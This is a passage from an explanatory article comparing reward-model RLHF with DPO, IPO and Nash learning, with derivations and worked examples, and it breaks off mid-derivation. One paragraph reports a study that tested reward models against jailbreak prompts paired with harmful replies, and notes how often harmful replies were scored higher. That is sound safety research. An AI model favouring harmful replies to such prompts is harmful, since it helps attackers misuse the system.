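# Reward models versus direct preference estimation: whether aligning a language model to preferences requires fitting a reward

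## How comparisons are used to train a language model

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. It can then continue a passage fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on judgements of which answers people prefer. Training on those judgements is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In standard RLHF, developers turn the judgements into a numerical score, the reward, and then train the model to write responses that score highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) was a landmark of this approach, and ChatGPT made it famous.

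Since 2023 developers have also had methods that don't need a separate scoring model, most notably direct preference optimisation (DPO). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; September 2026 edition) lists Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 as open models that use DPO, and several of Nvidia's Nemotron models as open models that use reinforcement learning on preference feedback. Researchers still disagree about whether the reward is necessary, and much of the disagreement depends on details of how the methods work.

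### What a comparison holds

Each record in a comparison dataset holds a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response the labeller preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so it is good to check recent sources. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer. That answer was more accurate, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't record which of these differences mattered.

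Labellers often record how strongly they prefer one response to another, as well as which one they prefer. They may use a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers usually reduce this rating to a binary label before training. Lambert warns that the "chosen" response was only preferred to the one shown with it, and both may be wrong.

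The main reason to collect comparisons is that comparing answers is easier than writing good ones. Few people can write an ideal reply to a hard question, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct example to imitate.

The labellers may be paid workers recruited by a data vendor, or users who click on one of two replies in a chat product. Increasingly, the labeller is another language model, called an LLM judge. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs about a dollar or more, and a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. Some prompts don't need a labeller. In mathematics, for example, a developer can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Outsiders know much more about the training procedure than about the data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how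 its developers collected it.

People disagree about which of two responses is better, so we describe their preferences with a probability. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ and $y'$, let $g(x, y, y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$. The randomness comes from the choice of labeller, as in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). Each label is one yes-or-no draw with this probability. If 80 people in 100 prefer $y$, then $g = 0.8$, but a dataset with one label for the pair contains only a 1 or a 0.

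### Policies and the KL penalty

Given a prompt, a language model assigns each possible response a probability equal to the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the model is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The notation $\pi(y|x)$ means the probability that the model produces response $y$ when given prompt $x$.

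Two other policies matter besides the one in training. The behaviour policy $\mu$ generated the responses that the labellers compared. It may be an earlier version of the same model, which developers generally favour, or a mixture of unrelated ones. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before preference training, normally after it had learned to imitate example answers. Developers keep a frozen copy of it and penalise the new policy for departing from it. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

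$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

To compute the divergence, we draw responses from the new policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

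*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, so the policy should keep producing similar responses. Without a penalty, the policy also tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### Two-stage RLHF

To get from comparisons to scores one needs an assumption about how they are related. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model each response has a score $r(x,y)$, and

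$$g(x, y, y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$, $\log\frac{g}{1-g}$, equal the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean an even split. A gap of 1 means that about 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Adding the same amount to every response's score for a given prompt changes no preferences, so the data cannot determine the zero point of the scores.

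In the first stage, developers train a reward model to supply these scores. It is typically a language model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number. Write $y_w$ for the response that won a comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The loss is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is logistic regression, with the label as the outcome and the score gap as the predictor. The loss on a pair with equal scores is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the fitted probabilities approach $g$ as the dataset grows.

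In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the divergence is averaged over prompts. Text comes in discrete tokens, so one cannot simply differentiate this through a sampled response, and that is why reinforcement learning enters. The training loop samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, and shifts probability towards the responses that came out well. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update, was the algorithm of choice in the early systems. The loop is expensive. It needs fresh samples throughout, and PPO also trains an extra network that estimates how much reward to expect.

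### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the second stage has an exact solution on paper, and that one can use the solution to get rid of the stage. Fix a prompt. The objective is to maximise the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

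Now fold the reward into the denominator. Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the normaliser that makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise is then exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The normaliser does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum: take each response's reference probability, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale.

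One cannot use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But one can solve it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference the term cancels:

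$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

What remains is to put this into the reward model's loss and replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

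The method needs only the comparisons, the policy and the frozen reference policy. It uses no sampling during training and no reinforcement learning.

DPO still has a reward. The expression $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$, called the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's score, which is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, writing the reward in this form does not limit which preferences or optimal policies it can represent. Two rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt give the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every family of such equivalent rewards has a member that can be written as a log-ratio of this form.

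For each training pair, a gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The sigmoid factor is close to 1 when the implicit reward of $y_l$ is far above that of $y_w$, and close to 0 when it is far below. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight, the language model could degenerate.

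### When the two methods agree

DPO can reach the policy that two-stage RLHF aims for only if two conditions hold. First, the Bradley–Terry model must hold, so that $g$ comes from a true reward that a policy can maximise. Second, the policy class, meaning all the distributions the network can represent, must contain the optimum $\pi^*$. Two-stage RLHF also needs a reward network that can represent the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the two methods perform equally well and no method can do better when the policy and reward classes are rich enough and data and optimisation are perfect. They add that these conditions often fail in practice. InstructGPT, for example, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

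Azar and colleagues point out that the two optima can coincide even when the Bradley–Terry condition does not hold. This is unsurprising, since DPO's loss is the reward model's loss written in different variables. But if no true reward exists, unrestricted models agree only on the best policy for a fitted score, which is weaker than agreeing on the best policy for a true reward.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and 80% of people prefer $y_1$. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 1$.

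Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% preference for $y_1$ over $y_2$ corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4 = 1.386$. Only the gap matters, so we can set $r(y_2) = 0$ and $r(y_1) = 1.386$. Both responses have a reference probability of 0.5. The closed-form optimum multiplies this by $e^{1.386} = 4$ for $y_1$ and by $e^0 = 1$ for $y_2$, which gives 2 and 0.5. The normaliser is their sum, 2.5, so the optimal policy produces $y_1$ with probability $2/2.5 = 0.8$.

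The 0.8 policy does better than always giving the more popular response. It gets a reward of 1.109 with a KL penalty of 0.193, for a net of 0.916. Always giving the more popular response gets the full reward of 1.386 but incurs a KL penalty of 0.693, for a net of 0.693. Staying at the reference policy also nets 0.693, because it gets half the reward with no penalty.

DPO reaches the same policy without computing a reward first. With a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$, its average loss is $-0.8\log\sigma(u) - 0.2\log\sigma(-u)$, where $u = \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}$. This is smallest when $\sigma(u) = 0.8$, which with two responses means $\pi(y_1) = 0.8$.

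The match between the policy's 0.8 and the public's 0.8 is an accident of these settings. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the general rule compactly:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, the odds become 16 to 1, which gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.94. At $\beta = 2$, the probability falls to 0.67. The optimum also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy had given $y_1$ a probability of only 0.1, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ would give it 0.31, and the trained model would still produce the less popular response most of the time. Yang and colleagues regard such cases as violating a hidden assumption of DPO, although the substitution in the derivation is valid without that assumption.

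DPO removes the separate reward network and the reinforcement learning but keeps the Bradley–Terry score, which it computes using the policy. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) goes further by dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption, though it keeps the KL penalty.

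## What "fitting a reward" commits one to

Researchers who dispute whether alignment needs "a reward" may mean different things by the phrase. It combines three commitments, and a method can involve one without another.

Fitting a reward most visibly commits a developer to training a separate network that outputs scores. DPO drops that network without changing what the developer assumes about people.

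The score assumption, by contrast, is a claim about people. Under this assumption, each response to a prompt has a single numerical score, and the preference $g(x,y,y')$ between two responses depends only on their scores, $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y')$.

A developer who accepts this still has to choose a functional form for the score and a link function, the rule that turns a gap between two scores into a probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, the link function is the logistic function $\sigma$. A simple reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the prompt and response. Fitting the weights is then logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out. DPO's score is the implicit reward. In *Beyond RLHF* (2025), the score is a multiple of the log-probability that an ideal language model would give the response, and training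 is meant to recover that model.

Two less familiar methods make some of these commitments without the others. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) keeps the score but treats the link as unknown. Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the score but still uses a separate network, which takes two responses together and estimates the probability that people prefer one to the other.

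| Method | Separate network? | Score behind every preference? | Functional form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF | Yes, a reward model | Yes | Score from the reward model; logistic link |
| DPO | No | Yes | Score from the policy's log-ratio; logistic link |
| Kallus's method | No | Yes | Score from the policy's log-ratio; link learned from the labels |
| IPO | No | No | No link; preference probabilities enter the objective directly |
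| Pairwise preference model with Nash learning | Yes, but it judges pairs | No | No link; the network outputs a probability |

The entry for IPO needs a qualification, because IPO does assign each response a number, the average probability that people prefer it to a response drawn from the behaviour policy $\mu$. But this number only summarises the pairwise preferences, and IPO doesn't require assuming that they can be reconstructed from it.

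### Preferences that no score can describe

Suppose that people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry model each of these preferences requires a score gap of $\log 9$, about 2.2. Going round the triangle, the three gaps would add up to 6.6. But score gaps round a triangle always add up to zero:

$$\big(r_A - r_B\big) + \big(r_B - r_C\big) + \big(r_C - r_A\big) = 0$$

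So no set of scores gives these preferences. If the dataset compares the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, against 0.33 for a model that predicts the true probabilities. Because the scores are equal, changing the policy can't raise its reward, so both two-stage RLHF and unrestricted DPO leave it at the reference policy, despite the three strong preferences in the labels.

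The 0.9 is deliberately extreme. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so if everyone ranked consistently, the three rates could not all exceed two thirds. To reach 0.9, many people must contradict themselves, perhaps because they judge different pairs by different criteria. Three equal groups with the consistent rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B still produce a milder cycle, at exactly two thirds, and the Bradley–Terry fit again gives equal scores.

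Preferences can also violate the model without forming a cycle. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model requires that 84% prefer A to C, because the log-odds must add. If the true figure is 70% or 95%, no scores fit all three percentages, even though A still wins a majority against both B and C.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the triangle to measure how badly the Bradley–Terry model fails. For any three responses, they add up the true log-odds around the triangle and square the sum. The average over randomly drawn triples, which they call triangle-curl, is zero exactly when the model holds. They prove that, however big the network, DPO's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least an amount proportional to the triangle-curl, provided the preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 and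 the scores are bounded. (A network too small to express the right scores is a different failure, covered in its own section below.) Nobody can yet measure how large this effect is in practice, because the paper leaves estimating triangle-curl from real comparisons to future work.

### What the fitted score rewards when people disagree

Suppose a medical question gets three replies: a blunt answer, a cautious answer and a refusal. 60% of people rank them blunt, cautious, refusal, and the other 40% rank them cautious, refusal, blunt. Each person is consistent, and the majority votes contain no cycle. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit, with the blunt answer's score set to zero, is as follows.

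| Reply | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to cautious | Preferred to refusal | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The blunt answer wins a majority against each of the other two, but the fitted model scores the cautious answer highest. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer the cautious answer to the blunt one, but only 40% do.

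The scores do follow the average win rates, and this is no accident. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero. When the dataset compares all pairs equally often, this condition reads

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} g(x,y,y')$$

for every response $y$. The right-hand side is the response's total of actual win probabilities, and the left-hand side is the total that the model predicts. So the fit gets each response's average win rate right, even if it gets every individual pair wrong. A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted average, so ranking by score and ranking by average win rate give the same order. In the A-B-C cycle each response has an average win rate of 0.5, hence the equal scores.

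This ranking rule is called the Borda count in voting theory. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the result for a fit with a small penalty on large scores. The paper applies it to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller was.

### The defence: a reward only has to rank

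One defense of the Bradley–Terry fit is that the Borda count is a reasonable way to settle a disagreement. In the medical example, the cautious answer is everybody's first or second choice, while 40% of people put the blunt answer last. A developer who wants to avoid angering a large minority might well choose the cautious answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fit ranks responses by their average utility across people if people's deviations from the average have the same distribution for every response, are independent across responses, and satisfy a mild regularity condition.

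In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue more generally that a reward model needs to rank responses correctly but doesn't need to predict how many people prefer each one. For example, a system that draws several candidate responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will make the same choice under any increasing transformation of the scores. They replace the logistic link with a weaker assumption, that labellers choose the truly better response more often when the gap in quality is larger. Under this assumption, a model that agrees closely enough with the noisy labels is likely to agree with the true order.

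On their account, the logistic link is a special case that follows if each labeller perceives a response's true score plus an independent error from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. Normally distributed errors give a slightly different link, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone used in 1927. Sun and colleagues also tried training without the score gap. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it had won its comparison, and used the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They compared the classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, covering six base models and two datasets, and report that the classifiers are an effective alternative.

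This argument justifies fitting a reward when the link function is wrong, but not when preferences are cyclic, because it assumes that a true score exists. For populations with no common score, the defence has to rely on the Borda result, which requires balanced comparisons.

### What the comparisons leave out

Real datasets are not balanced. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that in general the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences, one for each pair of responses, between the true preference probability and the fitted one. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. When the model is wrong, the fit is therefore a compromise that favours the pairs compared most often.

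The choice of pairs to compare can decide the ranking. If 80% of the comparisons in the cycle are between A and B, with 10% for each of the other pairs, the best fit puts A 0.78 above C and C 0.78 above B. It predicts that 69% of people prefer A to C, although 90% prefer C to A. In the medical example, the order of the blunt and cautious answers reverses if the developer stops showing labellers refusals, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Only the vote between those two answers remains, and it puts the blunt answer ahead by $\log 1.5$, or 0.41.

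A score can fit the preference data well without meaning what the developer thinks it means. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model holds whenever winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$ respectively. The score is then $\log \frac{p_+(y|x)}{p_-(y|x)}$. A developer can arrange this by always taking the "chosen" response from a strong model and the "rejected" one from a weak model. The scores will fit perfectly, but they measure how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one, not whether people would like it.

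Comparisons also carry no information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students with college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. To put numbers on their example, suppose 80% of users have high incomes and gain 1 unit of utility if the reply leaves the grant out, while the other 20% gain 10 units if the reply mentions it. Mentioning the grant gives an average utility of 2, and leaving it out gives 0.8. But users prefer the reply without the grant in 80% of the comparisons, so its fitted reward is higher by $\log 4$. The labels would be the same if mentioning the grant were worth 100 units to the low-income students. Misspecification doesn't cause this problem, because the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly when there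 are only two responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ordering by average utility from comparisons, however many it has. This limit applies equally to IPO, Nash learning and reward models, because they all start from the same labels. In social choice theory, a voting rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the rule delivers. In the example the ratio is 2.5, and it rises to 25 if the grant is worth 100 units. According to Wills and colleagues, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang have since quantified this kind of loss for populations in which each person follows a different Bradley–Terry model.

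In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured an effect of hidden context on language models. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving, and paired each with a safe reply and a harmful one. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher 3.7% of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness labels did so 52.4% of the time. A model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time. The combined data did not record which standard each label followed, so the model merged the two standards into one score.

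To fix this, they estimated a distribution of scores for each response and judged the response by the bottom 1% of that distribution, which penalises replies on which the two standards conflict. In the better of their two versions, this cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on the helpfulness labels unchanged at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The method still uses a separate network, but without assuming that one number can describe a response.

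### Leaving the link open

Even if a true score exists and the fitted reward ranks every response correctly, a KL penalty makes the distances between scores matter, because the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then normalises. With $\beta = 1$ and three responses of equal reference probability, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Scores of 0, 1 and 5 keep the same order but give the top response a probability of 0.98. A correct ranking is therefore enough to pick the best of several samples, but not to optimise the KL-penalised objective that two-stage RLHF and DPO share.

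The distances depend on the link, which is why Kallus wants to avoid assuming one. He supposes only that $g(x,y,y') = \Phi\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$ for some unknown increasing function $\Phi$. Replacing the reward with the policy's log-ratio, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

$$g(x,y,y') = \Psi\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)}\right)$$

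where the unknown function $\Psi$ has absorbed $\beta$. The developer chooses the strength of the penalty afterwards, to meet a chosen limit on divergence from the reference policy.

One can learn both the scores and the link from the same labels because gaps between scores add. The gap between $y_1$ and $y_3$ is the gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ plus the gap between $y_2$ and $y_3$, and stretching the scores unevenly would break this. With three or more sufficiently varied responses, the labels therefore determine the scores up to a shift and a change of scale, which is all the policy needs once the limit on divergence is fixed.

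Kallus proposes several ways to do the fitting. One estimates the link by smoothing the labels against the current log-ratio gaps, and re-estimates it as the policy changes. A simpler one changes DPO's loss so that each term sums the gaps from two comparisons. In simulations with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, every method did well when the true link was logistic. As Kallus flattened the link near zero, so that small differences in quality hardly affected the labels, DPO earned less and less reward. The smoothing method did best throughout.

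He found a similar pattern when training Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts, although the smoothing method was noisy and the two-comparison loss was the most stable alternative. That test had only four repetitions. It also used another model's scores as the true reward, so it is evidence about the link, not about human preferences.

A reward still can't fit the cycle if the link is unknown. Under any increasing link, a majority for A over B requires A to score higher than B. The three score gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

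### Modelling pairs instead of responses

A pairwise preference model has no trouble representing the cycle, because it can predict 0.9 for each of the three pairs. But then every response loses to another one, and the developer has to decide what the policy should aim for. Nash learning answers this with a game. Two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the opponent's, with a KL penalty on each side. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, write the payoff of the player who chooses $\pi_1$ against $\pi_2$, for a fixed prompt, as

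$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_1,\, y' \sim \pi_2}\big[g(x,y,y')\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, and it satisfies

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[g(x,y,y')\big]\right)$$

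This looks like the solution for two-stage RLHF, with a response's average win rate in place of its reward. But the win rate is measured against the policy itself, so $\pi$ appears on both sides of the equation. Training therefore has to approach the solution gradually, by sampling responses from the current policy and raising the probability of those that win often enough to outweigh their penalty.

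The cycle shows the benefit of this. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A balanced Bradley–Terry fit gives all three equal scores, so the policy stays at the reference whatever the value of $\beta$. A rival that always answers C would win 78% of the time against it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.416, 0.158 and 0.426, and the same rival wins 60% of the time. As $\beta$ shrinks, the equilibrium approaches an even mixture of the three, against which no rival can win more than half the time.

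This approach requires a training loop with fresh samples and a second network, which is much of what DPO was designed to avoid. Fixing the opponent's policy at $\mu$ keeps the target from moving. As Calandriello and colleagues note, the objective is then the one that IPO maximises, which rewards a response by its average win rate against $\mu$. If both responses in every comparison come independently from $\mu$, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by the same quantity, by the argument that gave the Borda count. IPO and the reward model then put the responses in the same order, but with different distances between them.

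## Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues first posted IPO in October 2023, a few months after DPO appeared. To describe the existing methods without a reward, they wrote a single objective that depends only on the preference probability $g$. One choice within that objective gives RLHF and DPO, and another gives IPO.

### One objective for several methods

The objective contains a function $\Psi$, which can be any function that never decreases as its input grows:

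$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(g(x,y,y')\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The policy produces $y$, the behaviour policy $\mu$ produces an opponent $y'$, and $\Psi$ converts the probability that people prefer $y$ into a payoff. The solution looks like the optimum of two-stage RLHF, with the average payoff in place of the reward:

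$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(g(x,y,y')\big)\big]\right)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, gives RLHF and DPO. The payoff is then $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$, and averaging it over opponents gives $r(x,y)$ minus the average reward of the responses from $\mu$. That average is the same for every $y$, so it cancels when we normalise, leaving the RLHF optimum. Without the Bradley–Terry model, the policy that DPO and RLHF aim for need not maximise the average log-odds.

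The log-odds become very steep near 0 and 1. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% increases the log-odds by about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Azar and colleagues suggest that this may be undesirable, and this steepness leads to a more serious problem when the labels are unanimous.

### Why unanimous labels defeat the KL penalty

In the earlier example with two responses, 80% of people prefer $y_1$, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$, so DPO's optimum gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.8. If the dataset holds only five labels for this pair, there is a 33% chance that all five favour $y_1$, in which case the observed preference is 1.

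DPO's loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta u)$, where $u = \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}$. Even with a larger $\beta$, this loss keeps falling as $u$ grows, so it has no minimum at any finite $u$, and the optimum always produces $y_1$. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so each observed preference is 0 or 1. In the example, the single label would favour $y_2$ one time in five, and DPO's optimum would then never produce $y_1$, the response that most people prefer.

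Two-stage RLHF should have the same problem, since the best-fitting reward gap is also infinite, but Azar and colleagues concede that it may be more robust in practice. Developers regularise the reward model, so its scores stay finite and it underfits the unanimous labels. Suppose training ends with $y_1$ scoring 3 points above $y_2$. The optimal policy in the second stage then gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.95 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.73 at $\beta = 3$, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model.

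This is a real argument for fitting a reward, and Azar and colleagues make it even though they designed their own method to avoid fitting one. But the protection is a side effect, and its size depends on how strongly the developer regularises the reward model. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can also protect DPO by stopping its training early. They wanted a loss whose exact minimum stays near the reference policy even when every label agrees.

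### The identity choice

IPO sets $\Psi(q) = q$, the identity function, hence its name. The first term of the objective is then the total preference, the probability that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\mu$. A probability can't exceed 1, so this term can't overwhelm the penalty.

Write $w(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}[g(x,y,y')]$ for the average win rate of $y$ against $\mu$. The optimum is

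$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,w(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the two-response example, let $\mu$ be uniform too. Half the time $y_1$ is compared with itself and wins with probability 0.5, and half the time it is compared with $y_2$ and wins with probability 0.8. Its average win rate is therefore 0.65, and that of $y_2$ is 0.35. The gap of 0.30 gives $y_1$ a probability of $\sigma(0.30) = 0.574$. If all the observed labels favour $y_1$, the win rates become 0.75 and 0.25, and the probability rises to $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$. Under DPO, the same change in the data raises the optimal probability of $y_1$ from 0.80 to 1.

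| $\beta$ | DPO, observed preference 0.8 | DPO, observed preference 1 | IPO, observed preference 0.8 | IPO, observed preference 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | >0.999 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.535 | 1 | 0.507 | 0.512 |

Comparing the two methods at equal $\beta$ makes IPO look more stable than it is, because its payoffs are smaller and the same penalty holds it closer to the reference policy. A fairer comparison lowers IPO's $\beta$ to 0.216, so that IPO, like DPO, gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.80 when the observed preference is 0.8. With unanimous labels, IPO's optimal policy then gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.91. IPO therefore still overreacts to a small sample, but much less than DPO does, and the developer can control how much.

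### Deriving the squared loss

One could maximise total preference by training a network to estimate $w$ and using the estimate as the reward in reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues instead found a loss that needs only the comparisons. Define the difference between the log-ratios of two responses as

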